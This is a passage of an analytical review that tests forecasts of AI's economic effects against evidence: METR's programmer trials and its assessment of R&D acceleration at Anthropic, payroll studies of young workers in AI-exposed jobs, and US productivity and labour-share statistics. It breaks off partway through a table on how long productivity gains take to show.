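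The third is research output, such as patents per researcher, the time from starting a project to filing a patent, or the success rate of clinical trials. The question is whether output starts to grow with computing power instead of the number of scientists. AI Frontiers found no sign of this in May. Since then, AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, but mathematicians don't need laboratories, and patents and drug trials will take years to show a change.

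This test also separates the forecasts less well than it seems to. AI Frontiers lists Epoch's team among those who expect AI to automate discovery, yet Erdil and Barnett argue that research will contribute only a small part of AI's value. In the extreme scenario, ideas accumulate at 2.0% a year instead of 1.7%, a difference too small to detect in patent records. Of the main forecasts, only AI 2027 depends on a dramatic acceleration in research. That acceleration happens in secret inside one company, so access like METR's at Anthropic is a better way to look for it.

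### What each forecast implies for 2027, 2028 and 2030

The table shows what people could observe if each forecast were right. Korinek and colleagues print numbers for the three scenarios only for 2030, so the figures for 2027 and 2028 are calculated from their equations. "Relative pay" compares pay in cognitive occupations with pay in all others. The last row is based on the AI 2027 team's August estimate that events are moving at about 0.75 times the scenario's pace, and on the assumption that this pace stays constant.

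| Forecast | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (Acemoglu, OECD) | AI does 2.2% of work; 0.1 points of extra TFP growth in the year | 3.0% of work; 0.1 points | 4% of work; GDP growth 2.4%; relative pay down 0.7% |
| Substantial (Goldman Sachs, Aghion and Bunel) | 3.9% of work; 0.4 points | 7.1% of work; 0.8 points | 12% of work; GDP growth 5.4%; relative pay down 6% |
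| Extreme | 7.5% of work; 1.7 points | 17% of work; 3.8 points | 30% of work; GDP growth 15.4%; relative pay down 34% |
| GATE, default settings | AI can do about 30% of tasks; world growth 23% | world growth 23% to 30% | world growth 23% to 30% |
| AI 2027 as written | AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs; unemployment up about a point; AI research at least 50 times faster | a million new robots a month; "stratospheric" growth | rapid growth in the slowdown ending; AI kills almost everyone during 2030 in the race ending |
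| AI 2027 at 0.75 times its pace | the scenario's April 2027: one company has automated its coding, with little effect on national statistics | the scenario's January 2028: programmer hiring has nearly stopped and GDP growth is taking off | the scenario's October 2028: robot factories are multiplying |

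## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up work

Uplift matters far more to AI 2027 than to Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu's 27% labour saving is an uplift of 1/(1 − 0.27), or about 1.37x. Even an uplift of 4x would raise his ten-year total only from 0.66% to 1.8%. In AI 2027, faster researchers build better AI, which makes them faster still, so the later part of the scenario depends on a large uplift to AI research.

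Since late 2025, measured and self-reported speedups from AI have ranged from 1.04x to about 12x. The figures differ partly because they cover different people using different tools, and partly because some are for coding and others are for all kinds of work.

### METR's trials of programmers

The best-known trial, which METR (2026) has since tried to repeat, ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve) that they already knew well. METR then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they would have saved AI for the tasks it suits, and the comparison would have made AI look more useful than it is.

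The jobs took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), an uplift of 0.84x. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still thought it had saved them about 20%, so they misjudged the effect by a factor of about 1.5.

The slowdown finding is out of date, because METR measured it in a small group using early-2025 tools on code they had worked on for years. The gap between people's perceived speed and the speed METR measured is still relevant, because much of the newer evidence relies on people's own estimates of their speedup.

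METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, a speedup of 1.2x. The new ones took 4% less, a speedup of 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers it surveyed said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI, so the data left out work that AI made ten times faster. Other programmers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI even less attractive.

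To see how much this could matter, suppose AI makes three-quarters of someone's work 1.1x faster and the other quarter 5x faster. Her true uplift is 1/(0.75/1.1 + 0.25/5), or about 1.37x. If she keeps the second kind of work out of the trial, the trial will measure 1.1x.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in the data. The speed-up was 12% on jobs that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample. The programmers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help more, which supports METR's explanation. But 12% is still a small gain, and the data don't show how large the gain would have been on the jobs they withheld.

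Coding agents also made the timing unreliable. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR now calls the results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop people from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. The problem will also get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

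### What staff say about themselves

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In an April 2026 survey, the geometric mean of their answers was 4x, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. (A geometric mean gives very large answers less weight than an ordinary average does.) Seven months earlier, the figure was 1.25x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, staff votes in informal Slack polls averaged about 12x for the speed-up from the company's best internal model.

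There are good reasons to discount these numbers. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed as much as the programmers in METR's first trial did, their estimate of 4x would fall to 2.7x. This correction is crude because the programmers in the trial were less used to working with AI. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, the framing of its questions and its respondents' poor calibration.

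Some of the extra work may also be worth little. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives the example of colleagues who have AI chart every dependency between a project's tasks, which they would never have done by hand. If the chart takes an hour instead of twenty, a colleague can truthfully report a 20x speed-up. But if the chart was worth only an hour and a half of her other work, the gain in value is 1.5x.

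The meaning of a 4x answer is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict reading, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who answered "4x" might have been thinking only of writing code.

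The AI 2027 team accepts that staff probably overestimate their uplift but still uses the trend in the staff's answers. If people always exaggerate by the same proportion, the growth rate is right even though the level is wrong. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three doublings. But the exaggeration may not stay constant. As AI gets faster, people can take on more jobs of doubtful value, and the exaggeration would then grow with the uplift.

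Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines a day as in 2021–24. But AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls 8x "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### From faster coding to faster AI progress

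Even an accurate 4x uplift in coding would speed up research much less than fourfold. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding, and AI makes that half four times faster:

total speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6x

A project that took 100 hours now takes 62.5, because coding fell from 50 hours to 12.5 and the other 50 hours of work didn't change. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 2x.

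This assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work as before. In practice, researchers might use cheap code to replace some of the other work, for example by running five quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa allows for this with the formula

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the researcher's total uplift, β the share of time spent coding before AI, g the coding uplift and σ the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. With half the time spent coding and a 4x coding uplift, U is the 1.6x above when σ = 0, approaches 2x as σ approaches 1, and is 2.5x when σ = 2.

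Kwa prefers to start from the amount of code people write, because that also reflects changes in how they spend their time. If each researcher writes eight times as much code and σ is 1, the total uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8x. The uplift stays between 2.75x and 2.91x for any σ from 0.5 to 2. If code were a good substitute for other work, researchers would have moved more of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour would explain the eightfold increase.

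The estimate depends more on how valuable the extra code is. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2x after adjusting for this and for AI helping most with unimportant code. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x from coding tools alone, though other METR researchers disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

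Research also needs chips for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. AI 2027 assumes that better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress and that training with more computing power accounts for the rest. The table combines these steps, assuming that the mix of work stays fixed, with half of it coding, and that computing power keeps growing at the same rate.

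| Coding uplift | Researcher's total uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.09x | 1.05x | 1.02x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.15x |
| unlimited | 2x | 1.46x | 1.23x |

On these assumptions, AI that wrote code instantly would speed up AI progress by less than a quarter. For progress to speed up more, AI would also have to help with the rest of research, such as interpreting results and choosing experiments (the "research taste" of AI 2027), or researchers would have to find ways to replace that work with code.

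### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure the last column directly by looking at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, rather than by timing individuals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the estimate that led the AI 2027 authors to bring their forecasts forward in November.

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its AI for the analysis.

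Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Changing the assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks moves the estimate to between 1.1x and 2.9x, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models, possibly because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep.

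Anthropic's progress might also have jumped once without speeding up permanently. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points to evidence that the model belonged to a new tier of larger models, in which case progress could slow again afterwards. The paper also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the tests in its own index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Progress could also have both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted the data quite well.

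METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It is much less certain of its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and that guess applies only to October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

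If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the true acceleration is 1.3x, the same share puts AI's contribution at 1.24x. That is roughly what instant coding would give in the table, and 1.8x is far more than coding alone could produce.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this material could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, especially for the 80% figure. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged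 that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's own figures broadly agree with METR's. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below 2x. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2x, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it accepted that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. Anthropic had some reason to keep its estimate below 2x, because a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI would meet a threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

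### How fast would the researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger uplift to researchers. She works through the table from right to left. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If research depends equally on labour and computing power, labour then has to speed up by the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. Cotra tentatively estimates an uplift of about 10x.

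Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the 12x from the Slack polls. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR treats the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. Applying Greenblatt's formula to the 1.24x above instead, without any allowance for harder ideas, gives an uplift of only about 2x. So METR's report is compatible with researchers working twice as fast or ten times as fast.

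None of this contradicts the 1.04x to 1.2x speedup from METR's second trial. The programmers in that trial worked on open-source projects with the public tools of late 2025, and many of the keenest AI users did not take part. Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models a year later, inside a company that can reorganise its work around them. Their gains are better evidence for judging AI 2027, which depends on what happens inside a leading AI company, but the open-source trial is probably closer to the experience of an ordinary firm in 2025.

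### Other office work, and what firms gain

Trials outside software show the same gap between a single task and a whole job. The 81% productivity gain in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* came from tasks the researchers set. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) instead studied the ordinary work of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, choosing at random who would get an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no change in the number or kinds of tasks people did.

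Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, an uplift of about 1.05x for the whole job. Gains on particular tasks can still be large. Acemoglu's 27% saving, applied to a fifth of someone's week, would also free up about two hours. The tool was much less capable than the agents firms can buy now, so the trial is better evidence of how gains shrink when measured across a whole job instead of a single task than of how large they are today.

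Time saved on a job can also fail to raise the firm's output. It helps only if the worker does something useful with it and no slower step, like Coey's building inspector, holds up the result. At Anthropic, an experiment may take an afternoon to set up instead of two days but still have to wait for chips.

Most firms also use AI too little to gain much yet. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives who used AI averaged 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during those hours, they would get an extra 1.5 hours of work done, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. An executive could easily miss a gain of that size, which may partly explain why nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity.

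## Employment records of workers exposed to AI

Surveys of executives can miss small changes in employment. A firm that hires slightly fewer graduates each year may not attribute this to AI, or may not notice it. Payroll and tax records can reveal such changes. In several countries, they show that young people are finding it harder to get jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

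### Comparing jobs by exposure

Employment records rarely show whether a worker uses AI, so most researchers rely on exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do. They group occupations by exposure, often using the same GPT-4 ratings as Acemoglu, and compare how employment in each group changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Estimating AI's effect on pay requires comparing changes in earnings rather than levels. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that Danes who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who didn't use them. The users already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so the gap isn't evidence that chatbots raised their pay.

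The usual method is difference-in-differences. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, and their figures for Americans aged 22 to 25 show how the method works. In the table, employment in November 2022 equals 100.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

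The difference between the two changes is

(89 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −21 points

If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would also have reached 110. The actual figure of 89 is 19% lower, which is the study's headline result.

The comparison removes anything that affects all young workers equally. It isolates the effect of AI only if employment in both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which is a strong assumption. The exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, while the others include cleaning and manual labour, and many things besides AI have affected office work since 2022.

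A problem that affected office work in general should also affect older workers, but employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

### The Stanford payroll studies

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published the first version of this research, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025. Their data come from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. The latest version, which they announced in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* in August 2026, follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

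Total employment at the firms has risen by about 6% since ChatGPT's release, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. The shortfall in jobs is confined to workers aged 22 to 25. They make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them had exposed jobs in 2022, so the shortfall amounts to only about 1% of employment at these firms.

The three published headline figures overstate how fast the gap grew because they mix two measures. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* gave 13% and the November 2025 version gave 16%, both from a statistical model that adjusts for shocks to individual firms. The 19% comes from the simple comparison above. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

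The employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs opened because firms hired fewer people, not because they dismissed young staff. Departures among young workers have fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Base pay has hardly diverged, though ADP's figures exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid office jobs.

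The most direct evidence of AI's effect comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where handing over is common. This link is weaker for older workers. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people mostly work with Claude. It's hard to see why higher interest rates, for example, would produce this pattern.

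National statistics show a much smaller gap. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, which is within the margin of error. The ADP data show a relative fall of 13 points over a comparable period. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for some of the difference. The finding looks fairly secure for office-based industries, but the 19% figure isn't a reliable estimate for the whole economy.

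### Records from other sources

A Census Bureau working paper from April 2026, described by Silicon Canals, found a similar pattern in other American data. It compared industries within each state and estimated that early-career employment in the most exposed group was 12% lower ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

Evidence of layoffs is rarer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman and colleagues (2026), who studied unemployment insurance claims in California and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

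*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. As in the United States, fewer contracts are ending, so the change comes from hiring. Gizmodo reports that an Irish government study reached the same conclusion.

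The Canadian evidence is more mixed. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found little sign that AI is to blame for weak youth hiring. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier study for the agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown since November 2022 regardless of exposure to AI.

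The Bank of Canada studied how readily workers find jobs. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the workers least and most exposed to AI widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–19 to 13.9 points in 2025. The two groups lost or left jobs at almost the same rate. The comparison spans the pandemic and its aftermath, so it doesn't show that the gap widened after ChatGPT's release. The bank's researchers say their results don't establish that AI alone was responsible.

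### Rival explanations for weak youth hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding, and firms that stop expanding need fewer entry-level workers. Critics, including economists at Google, immediately disputed the first Stanford paper, according to Fortune (2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group has fallen behind that in the least exposed group since November 2022.

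| Adjusting for | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Amount of remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates doesn't change the result, but the test isn't decisive. The researchers measured sensitivity from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so the measure may miss what happened to software and finance companies. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

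Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022. The decline then continued for another 17 points, although it should have stopped at the 2018–19 level if firms had only been correcting their earlier hiring.

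However, the decline didn't speed up when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The rate was 5 to 6 points a year before the release and just under 5 points a year afterwards, with no visible break in the graph. If AI caused the later part of the decline, its effect happened to begin just as the correction ended.

Education is the hardest explanation to exclude. Adjusting for it halves the gap. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, so employers may want fewer of them. Alternatively, AI may be best at the written knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without the adjustment as a range. They also found a gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which learning loss among graduates can't easily explain.

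A general slowdown in hiring could also reduce employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs first. If an accountancy firm hires only graduates, at 22, all its staff aged 22 to 25 are recent hires, and a cut in hiring shrinks that group at once. A warehouse that hires at 18 already has younger staff who will move into the group, so the same cut takes longer to shrink it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds, though in a smaller and noisier sample.

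Mehdi and Frenette add Canada's trade tensions with the United States and rapid changes in its population to the list. Tariffs mainly hurt firms that produce goods, where exposure to AI tends to be low, so in most countries they would probably narrow the gap. Weak demand for office work is a more plausible cause, but in that case output should fall along with employment. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has declined over the past two years in both France and the United States, while value added has trended upwards.

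Comparing younger and older people in the same occupation can rule out explanations that affect the whole occupation, unless firms respond to a problem there by cutting beginners first. Comparing occupations within the same firm can rule out explanations that affect the whole firm, such as tariffs or costly loans. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this, young people's employment still fell in exposed jobs, but the estimates were less precise and changed noticeably when they improved their data processing. Neither comparison can rule out a cause specific to young people in office jobs, such as remote work, which may make beginners harder to train. The effects of remote work are also hard to separate from those of AI, because jobs that people can do from home tend to be easier to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026)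 points out.

### Why data on firms would help most

If AI is reducing young people's employment, their jobs should disappear fastest at the firms that use it most, and only after those firms start using it. Exposure can't be used to test this because it is measured by occupation. An accountancy firm that bans chatbots has the same exposure as one that has reorganised around them.

Humlum and Vestergaard were able to make the comparison in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations from software development to teaching, and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs. Early-career workers' share of employment in these occupations had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points since October 2022, from roughly 8%. But it had fallen no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The data rule out an extra fall of more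 than a third of a point at these workplaces, which make up 43% of the total. At most, then, encouraging chatbots could account for

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

or less than a quarter of the decline. Nor did chatbot users' own earnings or hours change by more than 2%. Most of them (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks.

This is good evidence that early chatbots didn't cause the Danish decline, but it is weaker evidence about AI's effects in 2026, because the records end in December 2024, before coding agents were widely used. The comparison is also less clear because about 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that didn't promote them.

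By contrast, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that after US firms adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell sharply compared with other firms. The study used résumés covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations.

The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. A firm that hires a specialist to install AI has probably changed its work more than one that only encourages chatbot use, but it may also have been about to reorganise anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements reliably show which tools people use. The French evidence doesn't resolve the disagreement. Bergeaud and colleagues found that heavy AI users employ about as many people as other firms, but that finding covers total employment, not young workers.

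Better data would record when each firm began using AI and how much it spends on it, alongside its employees' ages and occupations. ADP has the ages and occupations, but it keeps firms anonymous, so the Stanford researchers can't match them to records of AI use. Even ideal data would leave two problems. A firm might stop hiring before it adopts AI because it expects AI to do the work later. And a firm that uses AI well might win customers and hire more people while its competitors cut back. Comparing these firms would then suggest that AI increases employment, even if it had reduced the total number of jobs.

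### What the records mean for the forecasts

Most of the forecasts are compatible with these results. A shortfall of about 1% of jobs, part of which may be unrelated to AI, fits Acemoglu's view that firms will profitably automate about 5% of tasks in a decade. It also fits the modest and substantial scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, whose projections for pay and unemployment diverge mostly after 2027. Their model can't represent the main finding because it treats office workers of all ages as one group.

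The records are harder to reconcile with very fast growth in the next year or so. Payrolls show slower hiring in one age group, not the waves of job losses that Erdil and Barnett expect before such growth. If they are right, GATE's default run puts 23% growth too early, in 2027. GATE has no unemployment, so steady employment doesn't directly contradict the model.

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That is still possible, but for the Stanford gap to reach 50% by May 2030, it would have to grow nearly twice as fast as it did in the year to June 2026, and AI would have to be responsible for the whole gap.

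AI 2027 predicts that the job market for junior software engineers will be in turmoil by late 2026, and the evidence broadly supports this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include software development among the occupations where young people's employment has fallen substantially, and Humlum and Vestergaard found a decline in early-career software jobs in Denmark. INSEE reports rising output with fewer programmers, which the scenario would also lead one to expect.

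The cause is less certain. ADP Research found that the United States already employed fewer software developers in January 2024, before coding agents existed, than it had six years earlier. The gap for young workers also extends beyond software, since it hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations. "Turmoil" is also too vague to test properly. The scenario's next claim about these jobs is clearer, that hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped by July 2027. At 0.75 times the scenario's pace, that would happen in April 2028, and monthly payroll records could show whether it does.

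## Productivity statistics, adoption surveys and asset prices

Payroll records show who is finding it harder to get work, but most of the forecasts are about output and productivity, which governments measure for the whole economy. The latest American figures show that the economy is growing fast and that workers receive an unusually small share of national income.

| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Latest figure | For comparison |
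|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, annual rate | 4.3% | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| Labour productivity, change on a year earlier | 2.4% | 2.2% a year on average since 1947 |
| Labour share, businesses outside farming | 52.7% | lowest since the series began in 1947 |
| Employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income | 49.6% | 2026 on track to be the only year below half since 1929 |

The growth figure comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and the next two rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The last row comes from Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The government first estimated the productivity figure at 2.1% and raised it to 2.4% in December.

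The 4.3% is an annualized rate, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months. Quarterly rates vary widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts a rate of only 0.2% at the end of 2025. Over the year to the third quarter, nonfarm business output rose by 2.6%, well below the 3.5% GDP growth that economists expect if AI progresses rapidly.

The two labour shares differ because the 52.7% figure covers only private business and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, while the 49.6% figure excludes that estimate but includes government staff. Korinek and colleagues' model starts from a third figure, 60%, so only changes in the share are comparable. In their substantial scenario, the share falls by 3.9 points by 2030, or about 1.1 points a year. The business figure fell from 52.8% to 52.7% between the second and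 third quarters.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP by prompting companies to spend on data centres or by helping people produce more. Only the second effect is directly relevant to most of the forecasts, and it is much harder to detect.

Investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and investment in software at 9.6%, according to the first estimates in Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. But GDP counts only what a country produces:

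GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys $1 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million and GDP stays the same. In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that the two effects roughly cancelled out in the third quarter. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American builders.

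The boom can still affect the economy even though it cancels out in the accounts. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to rising share prices, which AI has pushed up. But data centres compete with other projects for builders and loans. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3%, and Baker notes that investment in other kinds of buildings has been falling since the start of 2025. These effects depend on companies continuing to build data centres.

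Gains from using AI should raise output per hour at the firms that buy it, so productivity is a better measure of them than GDP, although a finished data centre also raises output per hour because it needs few staff. Official productivity figures also vary enough by sector to support claims of either a boom or a slump. Over the past year, productivity rose by 5.0% at corporations outside finance and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing.

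### Adoption surveys

Another approach is to ask firms how much they use AI and work out what effect that should have, but survey results vary widely. The Census Bureau found that 18% of American firms were using AI in late 2025, while AI Frontiers, also using Census data, put use below 10% in most sectors in May 2026. Yotzov and colleagues' survey found that 69% of firms were using AI.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. The Census Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. A baker who had a chatbot write a job advertisement could truthfully answer no to the first question but should answer yes to the second. The reported rate rose sharply with the new question, so combining the two series shows a surge in adoption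 that is partly due to the change in wording.

Measured adoption also depends on whether firms or workers are counted. In an economy with 99 firms of ten employees each and one firm of 990, if the large firm and nine of the small ones use AI, 10% of firms are users, but they employ 55% of the workers. A survey of mostly large firms will therefore show much higher adoption than one that includes all small firms.

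None of these percentages measures how much work AI does. Korinek and colleagues put that at 1.4% in mid-2026, partly by guesswork, with an uplift of 1.35x to 1.57x. Their formula then gives a total TFP gain of

0.6 × 0.014 × ln(1.35) ≈ 0.25%

at the lower uplift and 0.38% at the higher one. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.06 to 0.1 percentage points a year. The gain in the latest year was probably larger, since use has grown, but the estimate suggests that using AI accounts for only a small part of recent productivity growth.

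### How long a gain takes to show

Whether anyone could see a gain that small in the national figures depends on how much productivity growth varies for other reasons. Suppose it varies randomly around a steady trend, and AI permanently raises the trend by d percentage points. After n years, the average of the yearly figures has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, roughly its typical distance from the trend. By the usual rule of thumb, a gain stands out once it is twice the standard error. That takes

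n = (2σ / d)²

years. Productivity grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group, which gives a σ of about 0.5 points. Three years without a recession are a poor guide, so one point is a safer round number. The table shows the wait for both.

| Lasting gain, points a year | Forecast of about that size | Years if σ = 0.5 | Years if σ = 1 |
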